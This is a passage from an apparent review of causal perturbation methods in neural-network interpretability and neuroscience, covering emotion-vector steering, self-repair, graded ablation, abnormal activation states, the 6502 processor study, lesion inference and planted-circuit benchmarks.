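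*Reproduction Report (Part 1)* (Hong, 2026) repeated the work on emotion vectors and preferences with Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller open-weight model, but did not test blackmail, cheating or sycophancy. It largely reproduced the recording results. The vector for the intended emotion was the most active in 9 of 12 short scenarios that implied an emotion without naming it. For 139 of the 171 vectors, the correlation between activity and the model's preferences was above 0.3 or below −0.3.

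The steering results did not match. Vectors that were more active for preferred activities tended to lower ratings when Hong added them, and the correlation across 35 vectors was −0.962 instead of 0.85. Only 3 of the 35 changed the ratings in the expected direction. The changes were also very small, with "content" lowering ratings by 4.6 points on average and "hostile" raising them by 0.7.

Hong regards the strong correlation as confirmation that the vectors influence preferences, and counts it as a pass despite the wrong sign. This is too generous. A correlation measures how closely the points follow a line, however shallow the line is, and the original claim was about its direction. (The abstract says that 9 of 11 criteria passed, while the results table shows 10.)

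Hong attributes the reversed sign to positive emotion vectors making Llama reject harmful activities more strongly, which lowers the average rating. In an earlier version of the experiment, without the unsafe and misaligned activities, adding "grateful" raised ratings by 0.5 points. That fits the explanation, but the earlier version also used fewer emotions and stories. Reporting the changes for each category of activity would test the explanation more directly.

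The small size of the changes needs a different explanation. Hong points out that Llama's ratings are less spread out than Claude's, by a factor of 3.6, but this figure compares the averages of Llama's categories with Claude's individual activities. Llama's individual ratings run from about 400 to 1,600, so the real factor is closer to 2. That is far smaller than the difference in effects, since "blissful" had 46 times as large an effect on Claude as "content" had on Llama.

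The choice of layer may explain much of the gap. Hong steered only layer 21 of 32, about two thirds of the way through the model. Sofroniew and colleagues steered several middle layers and found that the "blissful" and "hostile" vectors had strong effects only in that range, even though the vectors' activity correlated with preferences at nearly every depth. Hong may therefore have added the vectors at a layer where Llama's activity still reflects its preferences but no longer does much to determine them. Repeating the experiment in Llama's middle layers, with random vectors for comparison, would test this.

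## Compensation and abnormal states after a perturbation

Lesions and patches are informative only if the rest of the network keeps working normally. If other parts compensate for the change, the behaviour may survive, making an important part look unimportant. If the change puts the network into a state it never normally enters, the behaviour may break, or even change as predicted, for reasons unrelated to how the intact network works.

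### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

In *self-repair*, other parts of a network appear to make up for a lesioned part. Kevin Wang and colleagues noticed it in 2022 while studying how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". A few attention heads, called *name movers*, copy "Mary" to the output. When the researchers removed these heads, others that had contributed little began to copy the name instead.

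Single lesions are a poor way to find such backups. Gong and colleagues ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by how much damage removing each one did. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 60% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. The figure rose to 94% when they ranked the heads by how much this damage increased after the name mover heads had been removed.

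Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair resulted from *dropout*, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to cope without them. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a language model with seven billion weights that was trained without dropout.

Researchers gave a language model 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured the importance of each layer in two ways. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a *logit*, and each layer adds to these scores. A layer's *direct effect* is the amount it adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer. Its *total effect* is how much that logit falls when the layer is removed, including any changes the removal causes in later layers. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller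 than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since later layers might depend on the missing layer.

When the researchers removed attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more. Some later feed-forward layers, which normally lower the logit of the preferred answer, lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two responses together made up for about 70% of the loss.

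The finished model never loses a layer in normal use, so it is unclear why it can compensate for losing one. McGrath and colleagues turned to Tinbergen's four questions and conjectured that the ability might have been useful only during training, if training occasionally broke parts of the network.

### Repair without a repair mechanism

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads from several models and tested them on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as

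$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the removed head's direct effect. If the head used to add 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Self-repair was common in later layers but usually incomplete, and it varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single clear mechanism, and identified two mechanisms that contribute to it.

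One of them is simple arithmetic. Before calculating the logits, the model divides its internal activity by a measure $S$ of the activity's overall size. Removing a head usually shrinks this size to a smaller value $S'$, which amplifies everything that remains:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so self-repair is 0.29 even though no other head or neuron has responded. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

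The other mechanism involves neurons that counteract the output of earlier parts of the model. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. A few neurons often accounted for much of this compensation, but they differed between prompts.

Rushing and Nanda also suggest why backup heads exist. Several heads may be able to do the same job, and the earliest one to do it may remove the signal that the job still needs doing. If that head is missing, the signal persists and a later head responds to it. In support of this, the backup heads began to copy names when the researchers gave them the input that the name movers normally receive. However, some types of head did not seem to have backups.

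### Treating removal as a dose

A lesion experiment shows how the other parts behave when one part is intact and when it is gone, but not when its signal is only partly reduced. It therefore cannot distinguish a backup that switches on after the damage from a part that always responds in proportion to that signal. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) separates these possibilities by varying the signal gradually.

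The researchers asked versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, each with seven to nine billion weights, whether statements were true or false. Every true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. They measured performance by the *margin*, the average logit of the correct answer's tokens (such as "true" and "True") minus that of the wrong answer's tokens. For each model, they used only the pairs it judged correctly, between 478 and 598 in total.

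In each model, they identified one or two *core* neurons that strongly supported the correct answer. Giving these neurons the activity they had for the partner statement reduced the margin by 53% to 57%. To vary the signal in a core neuron, let $a$ be its activity for the current statement, $a'$ its activity for the partner and $m$ the midpoint between them. Holding the neuron at a value $v$ gives the *dose*

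$$\lambda = \frac{v - m}{(a - a')/2}$$

A dose of +1 leaves the signal intact, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron its activity for the opposite answer.

Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much each of 81 later parts contributed to the margin at each dose. These parts were mostly single neurons. The contribution $E$ is the amount by which the margin falls when the part takes the activity it has for the partner statement, with the partner's core neurons at the same dose. A positive $E$ means that the part supports the correct answer, and a negative one means that it opposes it. Between doses of −1 and +1, the contribution was close to a straight line:

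$$E(\lambda) = b + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $b$ is the contribution when the core carries no signal, and $\gamma$ is the slope. The slope reliably differed from zero for 68 of the 81 parts. It was positive for 16 parts, which pass on the core's signal, and negative for 52, which the researchers call *counterweights*.

One of the counterweights is a neuron in layer 31 of Mistral. For true statements, its fitted line has $b = -0.404$ and $\gamma = -0.399$.

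| Dose | Contribution on the fitted line | Measured contribution |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (intact) | −0.80 | −0.77 |
| −1 (opposite signal) | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| −3 | +0.79 | +1.09 |
| −5 | +1.59 | +1.49 |
| −7 | +2.39 | +1.44 |

At a dose of 0, where the core signal is gone, the line puts the neuron's contribution at −0.40. The neuron still favours the wrong answer, but only half as strongly as in the intact model. Someone who compared only these two conditions would see its contribution rise by 0.40 and might mistake this weaker opposition for compensation.

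The researchers fitted the lines to doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested them at +½ and −½. The Mistral neuron deviated from the line by at most about 2% of its range. Across all 81 parts, the typical error was 9% of a part's range, and the lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variation, depending on the model. A backup that switched on at a threshold would instead have stayed flat and then risen.

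In the name-copying task in GPT-2 small, the law also held for seven of the ten later heads that the researchers could test. All seven had negative slopes, and five were among the heads that Wang and colleagues had called backups.

### Ordinary lesions on the same scale

The dose scale also shows why different forms of removal can give different results. Suppose a core neuron's activity is 6 for a true statement and 2 for its false partner, so the midpoint is 4. Setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of (0 − 4)/2 = −2, so an experimenter who meant to remove the signal has instead inserted the signal for a false statement at twice its normal strength.

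Replacing the neuron's activity with its average over a balanced set of statements gives a dose of 0 on average, but when a pair has similar activities, the divisor is small and the dose can be large. In the data from the four models, its absolute value reached 5.1. Using the activity from a random statement of the same kind gives a dose near +1 about half the time, which changes almost nothing, and near −1 the other half. Some of the noise in earlier studies may therefore come from doses that nobody had chosen or measured.

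### How far the linear law goes

Saying that 68 of 81 parts follow the law is generous, because the test required only a nonzero slope, not a straight line. The extra doses also lay between those used for the fit, where any smooth curve would predict well. A curve with a quadratic term had about one sixth of the straight line's squared error, although the curvature was slight. The law breaks down beyond a dose of −1, as the Mistral neuron shows.

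A part can have a negative slope without opposing the correct answer in the intact model. A part with $E = 0.3 - 0.3\lambda$ contributes nothing at a dose of +1 and 0.3 at a dose of 0. These measurements fit either an opposition that cancels the part's own contribution or a backup that works in proportion to the loss.

The counterweights also restored only roughly 6% to 11% of the margin that the intervention had destroyed in the Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models. This is far less than the 70% in the Hydra study, although the tasks and measures differ. Ahmad and colleagues chose parts whose outputs promote or suppress words related to truth, so the large share of counterweights may not be typical. They studied one main task, with a one-word answer, and accept that some parts elsewhere may switch on only after damage. Their claim that self-repair has a single explanation goes further than this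 evidence, but they have shown that a rise after a lesion is not enough to identify a backup.

### States that training never produced

In a hypothetical agent, two units encode the direction of food. Their activities are (1, 0) when the food is to the east, (0, 1) when it is to the north and about (0.71, 0.71) when it is to the north-east. Every normal state lies on a circle of radius 1.

Suppose an agent has two compass units that encode the direction of food as a point on a circle of radius 1, with east at (1, 0) and north at (0, 1). An experimenter copies the first unit's activity from a run with food to the east into a run with food to the north. The result is (1, 1), which lies outside the circle and does not encode any direction. The agent may still go north-east, as the experimenter would probably expect. But suppose a third unit becomes active whenever the two activities add up to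 more than 1.5. Their sum never exceeds 1.41 in normal operation, so the third unit has always been inactive and training has not shaped its effects to be useful. After the patch the sum is 2, and the unit affects behaviour for the first time. A lesion can cause a similar problem. Setting both compass units to zero produces a state that points in no direction, which is different from a state in which the agent has no information about food.

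Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, used a similar circle to show that swapping single units between normal states can produce abnormal ones. They proved that enough swaps will always produce an abnormal state unless the normal states fill a box whose sides line up with the units. They also found that three common ways of changing a language model's activity, including steering, moved it measurably away from its normal range.

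### When an abnormal state matters

An abnormal state is harmless if what is abnormal about it has no effect on the rest of the network. For example, if the next layer uses only the sum of two activities, changing them from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.1) doesn't change its output. The change doesn't affect conclusions about what the layer computes from its inputs as a whole, but it could still affect conclusions about what each connection contributes.

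Grant and colleagues built a small network with three hidden units to show how an abnormal state can mislead. The network classifies an input as A if the units' total activity is above zero. It has two natural inputs of class A and two of class B. The researchers added the average difference between the classes to the B inputs, which made the network classify both as A.

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
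|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, changed | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, changed | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The intervention changed the network's answer for the first B input to A, but only through unit 3, which is silent for every natural input. An experimenter who looked only at the answer would think that she had found the network's normal route to A. Grant and colleagues attribute the change to this hidden pathway for B inputs in general, but the answer for the second B input changed through unit 1, which is also active for a natural A input.

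An abnormal state can also have effects that appear only under other conditions. In an extended version of the network, a signal from the context normally produces a third answer, C, only if it exceeds 1.25. After the same change to the first B input, the signal only has to exceed 0.75. Tests with signals below 0.75 would not reveal this difference.

To partly remedy this, Grant and colleagues adapted a method that learns which pattern of activity carries a variable and then swaps only that pattern between runs. They added a penalty for swaps that produce states far from the average of natural states with the intended values. In a language model with seven billion weights, a small penalty brought the activity closer to normal without reducing the interventions' accuracy. In a simulated task with ten classes, training with the penalty alone reduced a measure of abnormality from 0.032 to 0.007,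 and the learned patterns worked better on classes left out of training.

However, the average of several natural states is not always a natural state. In the small network above, the average of the two A inputs has a total of 0, so the network does not classify it as A. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that smaller deviations do not rule out hidden pathways, and that they have no general method for telling harmful deviations from harmless ones.

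### Recovery after brain injury

All the compensation described so far happens immediately and with fixed weights, but an injured brain can also relearn. *Methods matter* (Bell and Bultitude, 2018) points out that researchers usually test patients days, weeks or even years after an injury, when reorganisation may have hidden what the damaged area used to do. Temporary lesions reduce this problem but can give different results. For example, permanent damage to the frontal eye fields makes it harder for people to suppress unwanted eye movements, whereas temporarily disrupting the same area with magnetic pulses makes it easier.

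Brain lesions can impair distant regions. Cutting out tissue may sever nerve fibres that pass through it, while some toxins kill the local cells and spare these fibres. Even when these fibres are intact, a healthy region may work poorly for a time because it has lost its usual input, an effect neurologists call *diaschisis*. Removing one part of an artificial network similarly changes the input to every later part, but the network cannot relearn unless someone resumes its training.

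An agent with fixed weights can still compensate through its behaviour. For example, a forager that has lost its sense of position might find food by following walls, so its score could recover during a run even though the internal damage remains.

### Designing a better perturbation

Decoders can read position from the ForageWorld agents' activity, but no one has shown that the agents use this signal to return to food. Simply erasing the signal would be a poor test. The agent might fail because the erasure put its network in an abnormal state, or succeed by using another source of information.

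A better experiment would shift the signal by different amounts, so that it indicates a place 2, 4 or 8 cells east of the agent. If the agent uses the signal to return to food, it should miss the food by about the same distance to the west. The experimenter could copy the signal from moments when the agent was in the indicated place, then check how far the resulting activity is from the nearest recorded state and whether any normally silent units have become active.

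A control perturbation should alter as many units as the real one and move activity equally far from its normal range. The experimenter should also repeat the test under different conditions, such as with and without predators, because some effects may appear only in certain situations.

To test whether the agent needs the signal, the experimenter could then remove it in several ways, such as replacing it with its average or with its value from a random moment. Rushing and Nanda advise against setting activity to zero, which tends to disturb its overall size the most, and suggest holding any rescaling step at its normal value. If the agent still finds its way, the next step is to look for parts whose removal matters only when the position signal is also missing. Measuring the agent's heading immediately after each change, as well as its later success, would help distinguish compensation inside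 the network from a change of route.

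## Testing the methods on systems that are already understood

Nobody has a full account of how the ForageWorld agents find their way back to food, so when two experiments on them give conflicting results, researchers have no independent way to tell which is right. In a *known-answer test*, researchers avoid this problem by applying a method to a system they already understand and checking whether it recovers the system's known workings. The method can go wrong by missing parts that matter or by picking out parts that don't. If it fails on a simple system, it is hard to trust on a brain or a large network. Passing is weaker evidence that it will work there, because the known system may lack the features that make brains and large networks hard to analyse.

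An early version of such a test was a thought experiment. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (2014), Brown imagined a neuropsychologist who examines a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. The ones that no longer show a proper picture all have damage to the video card. A computer does need its video card to show a picture, but knowing this hardly explains how the computer works.

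### Three games on a simulated processor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) carried out a test of this kind on the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and Commodore 64 computers. Other researchers had dissolved the chip's casing, photographed its circuits and traced the connections among its 3,510 transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. This made it possible to simulate the whole chip running real games.

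Engineers have a good explanation of how a processor works. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, using parts such as an adder and *registers*, which hold numbers. These parts consist of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the methods of neuroscience would lead to anything like this description.

The chip's three "behaviours" were starting up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Nobody played the games, because the simulation was too slow. The researchers lesioned one transistor at a time by holding it permanently on, and counted a behaviour as lost if the chip never drew the game's first frame. This clamps the transistor rather than removing it. Holding the transistors off could have given different results, as it did with the forager's command neuron.

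| Effect of the lesion | Transistors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All three games start | 1,565 | 45% |
| One game fails | 186 | 5% |
| Two games fail | 200 | 6% |
| All three games fail | 1,560 | 44% |

(The counts add up to 3,511, so one of them must be slightly off.)

The chip's designers finished it in 1975, before the three games used in the tests existed, so no part of it is dedicated to any game. Yet disabling one transistor stops only Donkey Kong, and disabling another stops only Space Invaders. This is a double dissociation, and chance can't explain it because the chip is deterministic, but it doesn't justify calling the first a "Donkey Kong transistor".

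A fault in a general-purpose part can still affect only one game. Suppose a stuck transistor makes one column of the adder lose its carry, as if someone adding 7 and 5 wrote down the 2 but forgot to carry the 1. A game that needs this carry before its first frame will fail, while the others start normally. The result depends on which sums each game does while starting, so testing a fourth game, or a later stage of the same game, could put the transistor in a different row of the table.

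### Recordings from the processor

Jonas and Kording also analysed the chip's activity, treating each transistor's switch from off to on like a nerve cell's spike. They began with *tuning curves*, which show how a cell's activity varies with some feature of the world. In Space Invaders, a few transistors were strongly tuned to the brightness of the latest pixel. None of the five shown in the paper directly helps set the brightness. They probably just behaved differently at different stages of the game.

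Correlations between pairs of transistors were mostly very weak, but a model that treated the transistors as independent predicted very poorly how often many of them switched together. Neuroscientists have found the same pattern in nerve cells and often hope it will reveal how the cells interact, but in the chip it comes from very simple interactions.

Another analysis used *Granger causality*, in which one signal counts as a cause of another if its past improves predictions of the other. This correctly showed that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations. However, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers in Pitfall, and in Donkey Kong it wrongly indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

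Finally, the researchers tried *dimension reduction*, which describes many signals as mixtures of a few. If $X$ is a table of every transistor's activity over time, the method looks for two smaller tables such that

$$X \approx WH$$

Here $H$ contains the time courses of six components, and $W$ records how strongly each transistor follows each component. Some components closely matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. However, this modest success benefited from knowing the answer, because the researchers chose six components by hand as the number that gave the most interpretable results, and they reported particularly clear matches from a list of 25 known signals.

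Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods reveal real structure but fall well short of explaining how the chip processes information. This conclusion seems fair, although they had no numerical measure of understanding, and several of the individual findings were correct.

Wang and Kording (2022), in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, used the same chip for a narrower test that does have a score. They perturbed one transistor $i$ at a time and measured the effect on every other transistor $j$ within half a clock cycle:

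$$\text{effect}_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\lvert x_{j}^{\text{perturbed}} - x_{j}^{\text{normal}} \rvert\,\big]$$

Transistor $i$ counts as a cause of $j$ if its effect on $j$ is above zero. In one stretch of activity, only about 300 of 36,000 pairs were causal, so a method that never reported a link would be right about 99% of the pairs. The researchers trained a network on half of the chip and tested it on the other half. Using recordings alone, the network identified causal links better than Granger causality and other standard methods.

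This test can't evaluate perturbation, because the correct answers it uses came from perturbations. It does show that lesioning single transistors is more informative when the experimenter measures the immediate effect on other transistors as well as whether a game starts.

### Objections to the processor study

When Jonas presented the work at an MIT workshop, some neuroscientists were delighted and others said it attacked a straw man, according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. Michael Lewicki of Case Western Reserve University agreed with the general point, but told Communications of the ACM that chips and brains are "not really comparable". Lewicki added that a whole field, working for decades with specialised tools, may succeed where one group did not.

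Jonas and Kording accept that the chip and the brain differ greatly, but argue that many of the differences make the chip easier to study. It has one type of transistor and no randomness, and experimenters can manipulate all of it. This is only a partial answer, because the chip is also unusually brittle. Nearly half of the lesions stopped every game, and a crash reveals little about what the damaged part did. In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster points out that brain lesions are more likely to change behaviour subtly. In one study of zebrafish larvae, destroying cells in an area thought to be important for swimming made the fish swim more often.

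Starting a game is also a coarse behaviour, because it involves many operations at once. Jonas and Kording agree that lesions would have been more meaningful if they had controlled which instructions the chip was running. For example, comparing a program that only adds numbers with one that only copies them should help separate the adder's transistors from those that every program needs. The Neuro4ML course notes suggest studying how the chip turns a push on the controller into movement on the screen, and lesioning several transistors together. Fakhar and Hilgetag's combined lesions revealed a conflict in their Space Invaders network that single lesions had not.

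Benster would add stimulation. An experimenter could set the inputs of a few transistors to every possible combination and record the output. If the output is off only when both inputs are on, the transistors form a NAND logic gate. An adder that takes two eight-bit numbers and a carry has 17 inputs and therefore 131,072 input combinations, few enough to test in a simulation. This would probably work on the chip, but only if the experimenter knew where each module began and ended. Benster acknowledges that nobody knows whether a brain divides into such modules. The same is true of many trained networks.

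### Simulated patients

Researchers who study stroke patients can't choose the lesions. Strokes follow blood vessels, so they tend to damage the same groups of regions together. Suppose a function depends only on region A, and 100 patients have the following lesions:

| | B damaged | B intact |
|---|---|---|
| A damaged (all impaired) | 40 | 10 |
| A intact (none impaired) | 10 | 40 |

Of the 50 patients with damage to B, 40 are impaired, compared with 10 of the other 50. A *univariate* method, which analyses each region separately, will wrongly implicate B. A *multivariate* method, which analyses the regions together, can show that damage to B makes no difference once the state of A is known.

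Zavaglia, Malherbe and colleagues (2024), in *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches*, measured how serious this problem is. They used the real lesions of 581 stroke patients, mapped onto 41 brain regions, but invented the patients' test scores. A single region determined the score in 41 models, and a pair of regions did in 50 others. In the *binary* models each region was either damaged or intact, while in the *graded* models the score depended on how much of the region survived.

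The regions in each pair interacted in one of three ways. In the binary version, *synergistic* pairs produced a normal score only if both regions were intact, and *redundant* pairs produced an abnormal score only if both were damaged. With *mutual inhibition*, the score was abnormal if exactly one region was damaged, much as in the Sprague effect.

The two univariate methods were lesion-symptom correlation, which correlates damage to a region with the score, and lesion-symptom mapping, which compares the scores of patients with and without damage there. The multivariate methods were multi-area pattern prediction, which measures how much worse a program predicts the scores without data on one region, and Shapley value analysis. The table shows the percentage of regions that each method correctly classified as contributing or not.

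| Model | Correlation | Mapping | Pattern prediction | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One region, binary | 33 | 48 | 100 | 100 |
| One region, graded | 29 | 46 | 96 | 95 |
| Synergistic pair, binary | 22 | 35 | 100 | 100 |
| Redundant pair, binary | 39 | 47 | 98 | 93 |
| Mutual inhibition, binary | 41 | 47 | 95 | 95 |
| Synergistic pair, graded | 19 | 33 | 53 | 59 |
| Redundant pair, graded | 19 | 33 | 52 | 64 |
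| Mutual inhibition, graded | 23 | 45 | 79 | 94 |

Most errors were false alarms. In the binary one-region models, lesion-symptom mapping always found the right region, but it also wrongly flagged about 21 of the other 40. Correcting for the total size of each patient's lesions raised its accuracy from 48% to 71%, still well below that of the multivariate methods.

The multivariate methods also implicated many irrelevant regions in the graded synergistic and redundant pairs, but assigned them only 8% to 19% of the total credit, compared with 87% to 89% under the univariate methods.

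The perfect scores are partly due to the design of the simulations. Both multivariate methods used a decision tree, which learns a series of yes-or-no splits, and the correct rule in a binary one-region model is a single such split. Real functions may not switch at a threshold or follow the borders of 41 regions. Zavaglia and colleagues also tried several ways of training the multivariate methods and kept the most accurate results. If they judged accuracy by how well the methods found the true regions, researchers could not make the same choice with real patients, for whom the true regions are unknown.

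Both multivariate methods remained 98% accurate in one-region models with 10% random noise. For redundant pairs with the same level of noise, the paper reports that pattern prediction was 100% accurate but also that it assigned 95% of its credit to the wrong regions, and these figures are difficult to reconcile. An earlier comparison of five univariate and eight multivariate methods found no clear winner, so the multivariate advantage may be specific to the methods tested here.

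### Trained networks as a test bed

Lindsay argues that trained networks are better than processors for testing the tools of neuroscience. The networks are more like brains, for example by processing information in parallel, and some predict activity in real brains.

Usually nobody knows how a trained network works, so it seems impossible to test a method by comparing its results with a known answer. Lindsay sees not knowing as an advantage, because researchers who know the answer may steer their analysis towards it. Simple artificial test data may also favour methods that find the kinds of mechanism researchers already expect.

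Lindsay would therefore judge a method by whether its findings lead to successful predictions. Imagine a network that recognises handwritten digits in noisy images, and a method that separates its activity into patterns related to the digit and patterns related to the noise. If the separation is right, removing the noise patterns should improve recognition. Lindsay proposes four grades for the outcome:

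1. The method gives no interpretable result.
2. The result offers some intuition, but is too vague to act on.
3. The result is clear enough to suggest an experiment.
4. The experiment confirms the result.

Researchers would choose the methods and networks in advance and report every outcome, so that failures did not go unpublished.

This procedure can confirm what a method finds, but it can't show how much the method missed, because there is no list of the true parts. A prediction can also succeed for the wrong reason, as it did when Grant and colleagues' intervention produced its effect through a unit that is normally inactive.

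### Planted mechanisms

Researchers can know how a trained network works if they plant the mechanism themselves. *InterpBench* (2024), by Gupta and colleagues, is a collection of 86 transformers built this way. The researchers start with a program whose steps define a *circuit*, a set of connected parts that carries out a computation. They then train a transformer to use the same circuit. During training, they replace a part's activity on one input with its activity on another, and adjust the weights until the output changes as the program requires. Parts outside the circuit should have no effect on the output.

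ACDC finds circuits by patching connections and discarding those with little effect. On the benchmark, it found the planted circuits much more accurately than subnetwork probing, which learns which parts to keep. Its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of a method that estimates each connection's effect mathematically. A method that does well on the benchmark's networks may not work on large language models, but one that fails on the benchmark is unlikely to succeed on larger networks.

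When researchers have no planted circuit to compare with, they usually measure *faithfulness*. They keep the connections in a proposed circuit $S$, replace the signals on all the others, and compare the output probabilities with those of the intact model $M$:

$$F(S) = -\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_M(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_S(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge, so a higher $F$ should indicate a better circuit.

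Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether it does. They used ten networks from *InterpBench* and four language-model tasks for which earlier researchers had identified circuits. They used four automated methods to propose circuits of equal size, then checked how often each circuit gave the same answers as the intact model on new prompts, except in one task, where they counted correct answers. For this check, the replacement signals always came from other prompts. The table shows how often the circuit that did worse on the check had the higher faithfulness score.

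| Replacement used for the faithfulness score | Language-model tasks | Planted circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Activity from another prompt | 18.0% | 8.7% |
| Average activity | 27.6% | 12.0% |
| Zero | 41.2% | 28.9% |

Some disagreement is unsurprising, since a small change in probabilities can flip an answer and a larger one can leave it unchanged. In a separate experiment, the researchers made rival circuits by swapping parts of known ones. When they took the replacement activity from other prompts, the wrongly preferred circuit typically matched the model on only about one percentage point fewer answers than the better circuit. When they used zeros instead, the typical loss was about 14 points. In one planted network, zeroing gave the worse circuit the higher score in 72% of comparisons involving the planted circuit, with an average loss of 61 points. This is strong evidence against using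 zeros to choose between circuits.

Planted circuits were also more reliable references than some published ones. All ten reproduced at least 97% of their networks' answers, whereas the published circuit for completing Python documentation reproduced only 34%. Several automated methods found circuits that did slightly better.

Geng and colleagues suggest that replacing signals outside a circuit changes the inputs to its parts, so a circuit can score well because it happens to suit the altered inputs. To test this, they restored some of the intact model's signals in 100 cases where the ranking was wrong. This corrected 96 of the rankings, and the corrections held on new prompts. But the search tried up to 50 sets of signals per case and counted the case as corrected if any one of them worked. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would show how often restoring signals makes a right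 ranking wrong.

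## What a perturbation can establish about function

Holding a forager's command neuron off doubled the time the agent took to reach the food. This result could support the modest claim that the neuron affects the search, or the much more ambitious claim that it evolved to direct the search. The table orders five such claims by how much evidence they need.

| Claim | Applied to the command neuron | Evidence needed |
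|---|---|---|
| The perturbation changed the behaviour | Holding the neuron off slowed the search in these arenas | A comparison with intact agents over enough runs |
| The part contributes to the behaviour | The neuron's normal activity helps the agent find food | Controls that rule out side effects of the perturbation |
| The part is necessary or sufficient | The agent can't search quickly without the neuron, or switching it on is enough to start a search | Removal to test necessity, activation to test sufficiency |
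| The part performs a particular computation | The neuron keeps track of whether the agent has just eaten | Changes to the supposed inputs and steps, each with the predicted result |
| The part is there because training favoured that effect | Evolution kept the neuron because switching modes raised the score | Experiments that change the training |

A claim lower in the table doesn't always imply the ones above it. For example, a backup part can perform a computation without being necessary. Necessity also depends on how one describes the behaviour. The forager still reached the food with its command neuron held off, so the neuron was necessary for a fast search but not for finding food.

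### Causes as handles

In 2003, the philosopher James Woodward set out an influential account of what it means for one thing to contribute to another. Its basic idea, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, is that if C causes E, then changing C in the right way changes E.

Some ways of changing a variable do not show whether it causes an outcome. A barometer's needle falls before a storm because air pressure affects both, and pushing the needle down does not cause a storm. But if an experimenter sets the needle according to the air pressure, its position will still be correlated with storms. Similarly, giving patients a useless drug may speed their recovery through the placebo effect, even though the drug itself does nothing.

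Woodward therefore defines an *intervention*. As Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016) explain in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, an intervention that tests whether X causes Y must:

- cause X to change
- override X's other causes
- affect Y only by way of X
- be statistically independent of causes of Y that bypass X.

X is a cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y or its probability while the variables on other routes stay fixed at some value.

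Clamping a unit in an artificial network easily overrides the unit's other causes, because its inputs no longer affect its value. It is harder to ensure that the clamp affects behaviour only through the unit's normal role. The clamp may put the network in a state it never normally enters, and the agent may fail for that reason. Control perturbations of the same size, like a placebo in a drug trial, help show how much of the effect comes from perturbing the network at all.

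Because Woodward's definition includes the words "fixed at some value", a part counts as a cause even if a backup hides the effect of lesioning that part alone. Removing the part changes the behaviour while the backup is switched off.

### When a part belongs to a mechanism

Cutting a computer's power stops a simulated forager from finding food, but the power supply is not part of how the forager finds it. In 2007, the philosopher Carl Craver proposed a stricter test, *mutual manipulability*, under which a part belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour if changing the part changes the behaviour of the whole, and making the whole perform the behaviour changes the part.

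The worm *C. elegans* backs away when something touches its head, and a sensory neuron called ALML responds to the touch. An experimenter can silence ALML and see whether the worm still backs away, stimulate ALML without touching the worm, or touch the worm and record from ALML. These experiments correspond to lesions, steering and recording in an artificial agent. Under Craver's test, recordings are therefore useful even to someone who can perform lesions.

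Baumgartner and Gebharter object that nobody can intervene on a whole separately from its parts. Their example is the mimosa, a plant whose leaves fold when touched. The folding consists of a release of potassium ions, a drop in pressure inside certain cells and the collapse of their tissue, so it cannot change unless at least one of these changes too. Touching the plant changes the folding and its parts together, whereas Woodward's definition requires that it change the parts *by way of* the folding. Taken strictly, Craver's test would then imply that no part belongs to any mechanism. Baumgartner and Gebharter suggest using the inseparability as evidence. If every way of changing the whole also changes its parts, the best explanation may be that the whole consists of them.

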